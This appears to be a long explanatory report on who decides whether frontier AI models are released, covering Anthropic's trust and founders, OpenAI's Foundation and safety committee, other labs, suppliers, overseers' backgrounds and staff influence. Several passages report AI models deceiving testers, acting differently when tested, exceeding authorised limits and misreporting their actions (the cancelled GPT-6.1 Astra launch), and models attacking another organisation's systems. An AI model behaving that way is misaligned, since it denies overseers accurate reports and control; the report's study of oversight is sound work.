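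The trust had four members and one vacancy when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The newest member, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, was appointed that October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' role in picking the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

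Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported in October that the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The trust's powers appear weaker in the public documents. The Class T share carries a vote only in the election of directors. The charter that loops examined also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then ask its directors to step in, but the notice gives it no veto. Unless the undisclosed agreements go further, the trust can only block a decision through the board.

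### Can anyone overrule the trust?

Anthropic has always let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it explained that it included these "failsafe" provisions because the structure was an experiment and it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try". The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power over the board.

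Commentators disagree about what remains of this. loops read the charter that applied just before Anthropic went public and found no provision that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholder, so loops inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

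Three weeks later, after reading the new prospectus closely, Zvi Mowshowitz came to a different conclusion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely.

Both may be right, because they read different documents. The employees' Class E shares didn't exist under the earlier charter. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported plans for employee shares that would break ties on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes Class E as voting on "specified protections". The prospectus also gives the trust authority over its directors only "generally", which leaves room for exceptions. A power that once belonged to a supermajority of all stockholders now seems to belong, at least in part, to the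 founders and their staff.

Zinner's account of the final prospectus confirms the founders' 50.1 per cent and the trust's four seats, but how secure the trust's right to elect directors is depends on the rules that protect it, above all on how many employees the founders would need to override the trust. If they needed nearly all of them, the trust would be safe except in a crisis that united the whole company against it, but if they needed only half, it would keep its power only as long as the founders tolerated it. The founders might never have to use the override, since trustees who expected to lose a fight might not start one.

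If the chief executive wanted to release a model that the trustees considered reckless, the trustees might find out too late, since they normally see a risk report only after the decision. If they found out in time, they could ask their four directors to stop the release and replace any who refused. The four could then order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. The founders could keep him on the board, where they control his seat, but they couldn't give him his job back without changing the board's majority. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders could try to do that with the employees' help. These steps would take days or weeks, but a company can release a finished model in an afternoon.

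### OpenAI and its Foundation

OpenAI's arrangement is simpler. When it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control. The Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company but can appoint and remove all its directors, whereas Anthropic's trust chooses four of seven.

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is headquartered, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, reviewed the change and agreed not to oppose it on certain conditions. The most important condition for releases concerns the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee can therefore act on risks that OpenAI didn't foresee when it wrote the thresholds.

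Other conditions deal with conflicts of interest. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholder returns. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least one other director who was not on the company's board. OpenAI must warn the Delaware attorney general before it makes major changes to its governance.

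Formally, OpenAI has met the conditions about board seats. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as a director. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

It is much harder to tell whether the committee is a real check. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI is governed, because the law doesn't require it to publish much. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra, for example, nobody outside the company could know whether the committee had acted. If the public never sees the committee halt a release, that may be because it is weak or because it gets its way in private.

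Aprill thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly to hand out grants. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she says it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. The Foundation's 26 per cent stake is also worth more if OpenAI grows quickly, so even a director who cares only about charitable work has a reason to favour a launch. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, although they have less power over the board. The legal scholar Jesse Fried is more critical. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that the restructuring doesn't solve the underlying problem.

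OpenAI's history is the best evidence of what happens when a board uses its powers. On 17 November 2023, the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal.

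OpenAI's directors had the authority to remove Altman, but they couldn't keep the company together without him. Their successors have better legal protection but still need the same staff and money. They also depend on managers to tell them what is going on. During the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost in May 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them.

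Powerful overseers can also do harm. Fortune describes a paper that warns of the "Ben & Jerry's risk", in which people appointed to protect a company's mission hurt its investors and achieve the opposite of what they wanted. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever and the board later fought in court over sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors, and nobody outside the company can vote them out if they do the job badly.

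This is an argument for choosing guardians carefully and keeping some way to remove them, which was the purpose of Anthropic's failsafe. It doesn't follow that a company is safer without guardians. If trustees wrongly delay a model, the company loses money and perhaps its lead over less careful rivals, but a chief executive whom nobody can stop may do damage that is much harder to reverse.

### Google, Meta and the others

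Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and has no trust or foundation above it. Its head reports to Alphabet's chief executive. In August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as head from Demis Hassabis, one of the laboratory's founders. Shareholders don't vote on a post like this, so the change was an internal appointment. At OpenAI, a board that answers to a non-profit would decide who leads the company.

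Alphabet's chief executive answers to a board that shareholders elect. In 2025, the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly more than half of the shareholder votes through super-voting shares. As long as they agreed with each other, they did not need management posts to have the final say over who ran Alphabet.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has the final say. He is chief executive and controlling shareholder, with about 60 per cent of the votes in 2025, and directors who defied him would need his votes to keep their seats. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, according to Ya Libnan, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject. The shareholders had identified a serious problem but had no way to make Zuckerberg deal with it. That case concerned social media,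 but his votes give him the same control over Meta's AI.

Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which owns the company behind the Grok models. He is SpaceX's chief executive, and its 2026 stock market listing concentrated power in his hands, according to Ya Libnan. Anthropic's founders have a fixed majority too, but Amodei has to persuade three of his colleagues before he can use it.

Microsoft is closer to an ordinary company. It has one class of voting share and no controlling shareholder, so large investment funds have real influence over who sits on its board. In principle they could replace directors who were careless about AI. But they have a duty to look after their clients' money, and Microsoft has no trust or foundation meant to put safety first.

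Control also varies among the leading Chinese developers. In 2025, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned most of the company, directly or through other companies. At Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, a partnership of mostly senior managers had the right to nominate a majority of the directors. Developers in China also have to register public chatbots with the government before launching them, so neither Liang nor Alibaba's partners have the final say in quite the way Zuckerberg does.

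### Chip makers, cloud providers and investors

Some people argue that no single body controls frontier AI, because every developer depends on others for chips, computing and money. Anthropic is a good test of this argument because its dependence is very large and unusually well documented. Zinner puts its contractual commitments at about $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of that in the twelve months from the end of September 2026.

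Several of Anthropic's suppliers also own shares in it. After the November offering, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent. Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one. All these shares are Class N, so Amazon and Google cannot take part in Anthropic's general votes, despite owning 28 per cent of the company between them.

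Suppliers have more power through their contracts, which set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Google has promised up to $10 billion more, subject to conditions. AMD will invest up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic receives and installs AMD's chips. Broadcom sells Anthropic equipment, offers loans to help it pay, and now owns about $1 billion of its stock.

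As Zinner points out, the fact that suppliers have these rights doesn't show that any of them has used the rights to pressure Anthropic. The rights also have little to do with safety. A supplier could make Anthropic's next model slower or more expensive to train, but the financing terms Zinner describes concern money and deliveries, not which models Anthropic may release. A cloud provider could in theory shut a model down by switching off the computers it runs on, but it would then lose a huge customer and probably face a lawsuit.

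Suppliers also have little reason to hold a developer back. AMD's investment grows as Anthropic installs more AMD chips, and Broadcom gets paid only if Anthropic can pay its bills. Their influence therefore mostly favours growth. Google's interests are more mixed. It sells computing to Anthropic and owns part of the company, so it gains when Anthropic does well, but it also competes with Anthropic and loses when a customer leaves Gemini for Claude.

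Investors without votes can still refuse to provide more money. That threat is fairly weak for now because Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, more than enough to cover the next year's commitments. But that is only about an eighth of its $900 billion in total commitments. The rest will have to come from customers, lenders or new investors, and a company that delayed its best models for long would find all three harder to convince. The prospectus warns shareholders that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

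OpenAI's investors couldn't vote for the non-profit's directors, but during the company's 2023 crisis they helped to reverse the directors' most important decision within four days. Staff also pushed for the reversal, and it isn't clear that the investors could have achieved it alone.

Nobody controls the frontier AI industry as a whole, because no board, founder or supplier can stop every developer. If one company holds a model back, its rivals can release theirs. People have much more control over any particular model. Once a company has trained a model and has the computers to run it, the chief executive can usually release it unless someone with the power to intervene finds out in time and is willing to use that power. At Meta, the chief executive holds that power himself.

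## What training and experience do those people have?

Most of the chief executives who can release a frontier model came to AI as founders, engineers or managers. Of the six in the table below, only Dario Amodei has a doctorate. Three of the four people who lead the AI work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have doctorates.

The last column sorts their experience into five kinds. Research means having worked as a scientist, engineering means having designed technical products, and company-building means having founded or run a company. Finance means having managed investments or a large company's money, and public service means having worked for a government.

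| Person | Post | Education | Earlier career | Kinds of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI since 2019 | Left Stanford without a degree | Founded Loopt, a location-sharing app; ran Y Combinator, which funds start-ups | Company-building, finance |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist of OpenAI since 2024 | Doctorate in computer science, Carnegie Mellon | Researcher at OpenAI from 2017 | Research |
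| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic since 2021 | Doctorate in physics, Princeton | Researcher at Stanford, Baidu, Google and OpenAI | Research, company-building |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer of Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021 | Doctorate in physics, Harvard | Professor of physics at Johns Hopkins | Research, company-building |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive of Google since 2015 and of Alphabet since 2019 | Degrees in metallurgy, materials science and business | Engineer, consultant, then product manager at Google | Engineering, company-building |
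| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Head of Google DeepMind since August 2026 | Doctorate in computer science, New York University | Researcher, then chief technology officer, at DeepMind | Research, engineering |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta since 2004 | Left Harvard without finishing his degree | Wrote the first version of Facebook as a student | Engineering, company-building |
| Alexandr Wang | Chief AI officer of Meta since 2025 | Left MIT after a year | Founded Scale AI, which supplies training data | Engineering, company-building |
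| Elon Musk | Chief executive of SpaceX since 2002 | Bachelor's degrees in physics and economics, Pennsylvania | Founded software companies; ran Tesla; advised the US government in 2025 | Engineering, company-building, public service |
| Liang Wenfeng | Founder and chief executive of DeepSeek since 2023 | Master's degree in communication engineering, Zhejiang | Co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm | Engineering, company-building, finance |

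Anthropic is unusual in having a researcher, Amodei, as chief executive. His doctorate was on the electrical activity of networks of nerve cells, so he also has some experience of laboratory biology, a field in which Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic made Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer. From then on, he and Amodei, both physicists who had become AI researchers, decided together whether to release a model.

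Google replaced Demis Hassabis with another researcher, Kavukcuoglu, as head of DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Kavukcuoglu had spent 13 years at DeepMind, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. He set up its deep learning team and led work on WaveNet, which generates speech, and Deep Q-Network, which learned to play old video games. Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry. He became Alphabet's chief scientist and still advises DeepMind's teams, so the laboratory probably lost little knowledge. But Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, whose background is in materials, business and consumer software.

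Altman relies on other people's technical knowledge more than Amodei does. *OpenAI*, Palazzolo's organisation chart from July 2026, lists more than 30 people with power at the company and notes that senior technical and research leaders have left in recent years. Greg Brockman, a co-founder who stayed, reports to Altman and spends most of his time writing code. Altman has plenty of skilled people to ask. His lack of a degree doesn't show whether he can judge their advice, because he has worked with AI researchers for about a decade and may have learned a great deal from them.

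Nobody in the table made a career in computer security or law, although decisions about releases and incidents draw on both. Musk is the only one who has worked for a government, for about four months. Chief executives can hire people with the skills they lack. In principle, the people who oversee the executives could also supply some of those skills.

### How many of OpenAI's overseers are AI researchers?

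Whether a board looks technical depends on who counts as an expert. Here, an AI researcher is someone who has held a job that mainly involved AI research. Running a company that does such research isn't enough, and neither is a computer science degree.

The non-profit that controls OpenAI had eight directors in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Paul Christiano joined them in September, and the count below covers all nine.

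| Director | Main career | AI researcher? | Votes on the company's board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Co-chief executive of Salesforce; runs the AI start-up Sierra | No | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Start-up founder and investor; runs OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief technology officer of Facebook; runs the question-and-answer site Quora | No | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Cancer doctor; led drug development at Genentech; ran the Gates Foundation | No | Yes |
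| Paul Nakasone | Army general; led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | No | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Banker; founded an infrastructure investment firm | No | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Trial lawyer; general counsel of Sony | No | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | Heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon | Yes | No, observer only |
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research at OpenAI; founded the Alignment Research Center | Yes | No, observer only |

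Two of the nine are AI researchers, and they are the only two without a vote on the company's board. Under a looser definition that includes software engineers and heads of software companies, Taylor, D'Angelo and Altman also count as experts, which raises the total to five. Nakasone doesn't count under either definition, but he must know more about cyberattacks than most AI researchers do, and OpenAI's most serious known risk in 2026 was that its models could hack.

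Kolter and Christiano have more power than the word "observer" suggests. They vote on the Foundation's board, which appoints the company's directors. They also sit on the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and Kolter chairs it. The committee's other known members are D'Angelo and Nakasone, as of June 2026, and possibly Seligman, who was a member in 2024. Researchers therefore hold two of the four or five known seats, which is about twice their share of the votes on the Foundation's board.

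But they have no vote when the company's board sets a budget or chooses a chief executive. In Kolter's case, this follows from conditions that the attorneys general set. Keeping him off that board protects his judgement from commercial pressure, but it also leaves the board without a machine learning researcher when it votes on the company's plans.

Christiano has extensive experience in AI safety. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments about which of its answers are better. He later evaluated frontier models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation described him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate".

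Christiano's appointment also limits what he can do for the government. He is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates frontier models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will stay out of everything in that job that concerns OpenAI, and out of all model evaluations. Such conflicts are hard to avoid when so few people have this kind of experience. He now oversees a company that once employed him and that uses methods he helped to develop, which could make him more critical than an outsider would be, or more forgiving.

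### Anthropic's trustees and safety committee

At Anthropic, by contrast, researchers run the company and people from other fields oversee them. The table covers the four trustees whom Kahn listed on 21 October 2026 and the two members of the board's safety and risk committee whom KSL named six days later.

| Person | Body | Main career | AI researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Trust | Global health; runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative | No |
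| Richard Fontaine | Trust | National security; runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | No |
| Ben Bernanke | Trust | Economist; chaired the Federal Reserve, America's central bank | No |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trust | Astrophysicist; dean of science at Harvard from 2018 to 2024 | No |
| Vas Narasimhan | Safety and risk committee | Doctor; runs the drug company Novartis | No |
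| Chris Liddell | Safety and risk committee | Finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; White House official under Trump | No |

None of the six is an AI researcher under either the rule used for OpenAI or the looser rule. Dario Amodei was the only AI researcher among the directors whom loops listed in October, and the others are supposed to oversee him.

The trust used to have such a person, Christiano, who was one of its first five trustees in 2023 and left in April 2024 to join the government's AI Safety Institute. The trustees have since chosen a national security expert, a judge, an economist and an astrophysicist.

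Anthropic told investors that it intends the trust to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Fontaine covers national security. He has worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress, and spent four years on a board that advises the Pentagon. Bernanke covers public policy, and Shah covers social enterprise, meaning organisations that use business methods for social ends. No trustee covers AI safety, unless Shah has learned enough about it in three years on the trust. One seat was still empty in November, so the trustees could fill this gap with a single appointment.

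Stubbs comes closest. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and he was the first project scientist of what is now the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. He uses AI tools in his research every day and, according to Kahn, has written about how hard it is to reproduce AI-assisted research when a model can give different answers to the same question. Safety testers have the same problem, since a model may refuse a dangerous request once and agree to it the next time. Stubbs should be able to read a test report critically, but he will first have to learn the field's language, as the astrophysicists who moved into gravitational-wave research did.

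He will also need time. Bernanke joined the trust in July 2026 and Stubbs in October, so half the trustees had served less than five months when Anthropic went public.

### From trustee to executive

One seat was empty because a trustee had gone to work for Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026. He had served in three presidential administrations, led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and helped lead California's working group on frontier AI. When Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment, he planned to leave Carnegie that July and return to Stanford. Instead, he left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

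Cuéllar is qualified for the new job, and nothing suggests that he went easy on the company while he was a trustee. The remaining trustees are barred from owning a financial stake in Anthropic, a rule meant to leave them free to oppose its managers. But if they can move straight into senior posts there, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the people who make those appointments. OpenAI's arrangements with its outside assessors include cooling-off periods, and a similar rule for trustees would remove most of this worry. It would make the job of trustee a little less attractive, though probably not to people who have already retired, such as a former central banker.

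### The case for people from other fields

Anthropic defends its choice of trustees by arguing that AI will change much more than technology. When it announced Fontaine's appointment, it mentioned global health, international security and democratic institutions. The argument has some merit, because Fontaine might have special knowledge that a machine learning researcher lacks about how a foreign government would react to a powerful new model.

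People from regulated industries bring a more specific skill. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, according to Anthropic. Anyone who has done that knows that some side effects are too rare to appear in a trial, and that a clean result in 300 patients doesn't rule out harm to many people once millions take the drug. That knowledge would have helped the director in the earlier example, who was reassured by "0 out of 300".

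Narasimhan's experience with drugs might mislead him about AI. Unlike a drug, an AI model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Novartis also needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug, while AI companies generally don't need approval to release a model. Anthropic also emphasised Narasimhan's belief that AI can do a great deal for medicine, but that belief is a reason to release models sooner as well as to test them properly.

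Other overseers have managed crises. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, when he had to act within days on poor information. Seligman handled the aftermath of the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which is useful experience for a company whose models have attacked someone else's systems. Stubbs has not managed a similar crisis, but Shah valued his experience of leading large scientific projects across universities, government and national laboratories.

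The OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 is probably the best argument for such people. One of the four directors who voted for it was Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist and one of the world's most accomplished AI researchers. His knowledge of neural networks helped little in a dispute about candour, staff loyalty and investors, and within days he had signed a letter asking for Altman's return. The directors lacked someone who could foresee the reaction and prepare for it. The following March, OpenAI appointed Seligman and Desmond-Hellmann, citing their experience of "navigating complex regulatory environments", Inside Philanthropy reports.

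Outsiders may also be more independent. Most people who know frontier AI from the inside learned it at a frontier developer, and many have friends or former colleagues there. Bernanke's reputation doesn't depend on what anyone at Anthropic thinks of him. A sceptical outsider may be a better overseer than an expert with close ties to the company, provided that someone independent can explain the evidence.

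### A governance body or a safety body?

After reading Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz objected that the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The trustees' main power is to choose directors. That takes an ability to judge people and some experience of how boards fail. A former central banker, a scientist who has run a faculty and the head of a large charity should do it well. There would be little to object to if the trustees did nothing else.

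But Anthropic also asks the trustees to advise its leaders on how to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and they have to approve some of the company's risk reports. Suppose one of these reports says that a model tried to deceive its testers in a few cases, and that the company's researchers consider the cases harmless. A trustee with no background in alignment can ask who checked this conclusion, but will struggle to know whether the check was any good or whether the researchers ran the obvious follow-up experiment.

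Trustees can take advice, as judges and ministers do, but this works only if the advisers are independent and the trustees can tell which of them to believe. The people who know most about Anthropic's models work for Anthropic, so trustees who rely on them are asking the company to assess itself. The trustees could instead hire their own experts or consult the outside evaluators who already have access to the company. Even then, one trustee who knew the field would help the others choose between experts who disagreed.

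The objection will become more serious over time. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. For now, the founders' technical knowledge makes up for some of what the trustees lack, although it can't provide an independent check on the founders. After the founders leave, the four trustees, none of whom has ever judged whether a model is safe, would have to pick directors, and through them the chief executive who makes that judgment, without that help.

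One or two alignment specialists among the trust's five members would meet most of Mowshowitz's objection and leave room for Bernanke and Fontaine. OpenAI's safety committee already has roughly that mixture, with two researchers, a general and a technology executive. A trust made up entirely of alignment specialists might well repeat the mistakes of OpenAI's directors in 2023.

### Are Anthropic's founders "distinctly equipped"?

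In its prospectus, Anthropic justifies the founders' majority of the general vote by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. There is much better evidence of the founders' ability than of their stewardship.

inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes all seven founders as former OpenAI researchers, which is slightly too generous. Daniela Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, and Jack Clark was a technology journalist before he led its policy work. The other five pass the test used for the boards. Dario Amodei was vice-president of research. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, both physicists, were the first two authors of a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably as they grow. Tom Brown was the lead author of the paper on GPT-3, the model from which the first ChatGPT descended.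 Chris Olah helped to found interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

Five out of seven is a far higher share than on any of the bodies above. Any four founders can decide a vote, so the researchers among them could do it without the others. The founders are much better equipped than ordinary shareholders to understand what the company is building. They stand out less from their rivals, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have researchers of this calibre.

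A steward looks after something on behalf of others, and technical ability is only weak evidence that someone will do this well. The history of Anthropic's founders is better evidence. They left OpenAI in 2020 to pursue their own ideas about AI safety, and the group was still together when the company filed its prospectus. On the other hand, they owned about a tenth of a company whose expected value was $1.5 trillion, according to KSL, which makes their share worth roughly $150 billion. Even if they give away 80 per cent, as promised, they would keep about $30 billion, and the amount would depend on how well the company did.

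Some people who share the founders' stated concerns also criticize their plans for Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also thinks the prospectus understates the dangers. The founders may be right that a careful company has to stay at the front, but that depends on how rivals and governments would respond if Anthropic slowed down, and a doctorate in physics provides little training for judging that.

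Some of the seven have known one another for more than a decade, and all of them worked at OpenAI during the same few years. Because of this shared history, they probably trust one another enough to act quickly, but they are also likely to share assumptions that a newcomer would question. A vote among them is therefore a weaker check than a vote among seven people with more varied careers.

The founders' record supports giving them a large say over how Anthropic trains and tests its models. It gives much less support for guaranteeing them a majority in shareholder votes, which mostly concern matters such as who fills three board seats. Anthropic's lawyers and managers wrote the prospectus to help sell shares, so its high praise for the founders is unsurprising.

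### What a CV leaves out

Olah is one of the leading researchers in his field but has no university degree, so a count of doctorates would miss him. Liang's career before DeepSeek looks like that of a financier, but he is listed as an author on several of the company's research papers. The rule used in this section is based on jobs instead of degrees, which avoids the first of these errors. It can't measure what someone has learned from years of conversation with specialists, which Collins and Evans consider enough to make good technical judgements.

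Job titles can also mislead. An outsider would assume that a co-founder in Brockman's position spent his days in meetings. Skills also fade, which a CV doesn't show. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who is Anthropic's lead independent director, has a master's degree in computer science from the 1980s. It may still help him follow an engineer's explanation, but he earned it long before anyone had built a large language model.

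Several of the overseers have demanding jobs elsewhere. Narasimhan runs Novartis and sits on the boards of a university, a medical school and an industry association. Shah and Fontaine each run an organisation. Their CVs don't show how many hours they have left for Anthropic. A less distinguished person who read every test report might be a better overseer than any of them.

A CV also can't show what someone will do under pressure. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, then took part in the negotiations that brought him back. Of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo still has a seat. He may have stayed because he was a sensible mediator or because he was the most willing to give way, and his years at Facebook and Quora fit either explanation. Minutes of what he and the other directors asked before each release would be far more useful than a CV, but OpenAI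 doesn't have to publish them.

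## How much do researchers inside the companies decide?

Researchers at a frontier developer strongly influence what a model can do and what the company's leaders know about it, but few have any say in whether to release it. Jared Kaplan, who shares that decision at Anthropic, is an exception.

Much of researchers' influence comes from choosing what to work on. Managers set a team's goals, but they can't specify every experiment. If a researcher spends three months building a better test for deception instead of making training cheaper, her company may learn before release that its next model lies about its work.

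Others have influence because they write what the decision-makers read. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Whoever writes such a report decides which results come first and how plainly to state doubts. The director who saw "0 out of 300" would have drawn a different conclusion if the testers had told her that their prompts came from only 12 templates.

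Test results can stop a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within authorised limits and one of whether it truthfully reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The testers could influence the decision without a vote because the leaders accepted their findings. Accepting them was probably easier while OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face.

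### Does scarce talent have power?

In early 2025, a venture capitalist who had invested in AI for more than a decade wrote optimistically for Brookings about researchers' influence inside AI companies. The argument is based on supply and demand. An AI technologist had told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has grown, but few people can advance the state of the art, and the best of them earn $5 million a year or more. Because the work often takes doctoral-level training, a company can't replace them quickly and has to care what they think.

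The author also expects researchers to use this power well, because they hear more criticism than their bosses do, have less pride at stake in changing their minds, and have less reason to put the share price first. The last point is doubtful, since people who earn millions, partly in shares, stand to gain a lot from a successful launch. Brookings itself concedes that the line between workers and owners is blurred at these companies.

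Scarcity also varies by job. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026), a LessWrong post, says that plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and that turning down a job there won't slow anyone down. The post and Brookings may both be right, since the few people who can plan the next training run may be almost irreplaceable while most of their colleagues are not. In that case, only those few have the power that Brookings describes, and they aren't necessarily the ones who worry most about safety.

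In 2018, Google's staff won a promise from the company to limit its military work, but they couldn't hold the company to it. Nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military contracts, and thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the Maven contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

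Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) says that tech workers in general have lost leverage over the past few years, especially because of AI. Frontier researchers have probably lost less of it so far. But the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, they will need these researchers much less, and the researchers would lose power as the companies' decisions became more dangerous.

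### What the staff letter of 2023 achieved

OpenAI's employees showed their collective power in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Within two days, the directors had agreed to take Altman back. The signatories didn't get everything they asked for, since Adam D'Angelo kept his seat and Altman didn't rejoin the board until the following March.

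Scarce skills were only part of the reason. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, and investors wanted the same outcome. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

The staff were also trying to get their chief executive reinstated, which is much easier than stopping him from doing something. If they threatened to leave unless he held back a profitable model, no rival would hire 700 people to build less, and the investors would probably side with him.

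*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. More people signed than in 2023, but they addressed the government instead of their employers, and the statement contains no threat to leave. Some of their bosses signed too, including Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI later used the word "pacing" when it explained why it had slowed work on Astra, so the signatories may have influenced the company's thinking, though the attack on Hugging Face had also given it a strong reason to slow down.

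### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, had coined "pacing" in this sense, according to a letter she later wrote with two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI dismissed all three around the end of September 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

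OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

The three gave many more details in social media posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety overseers, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026). Korbak said the company had told him orally that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies for such an investigation while he was doing it.

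Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission to access it for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

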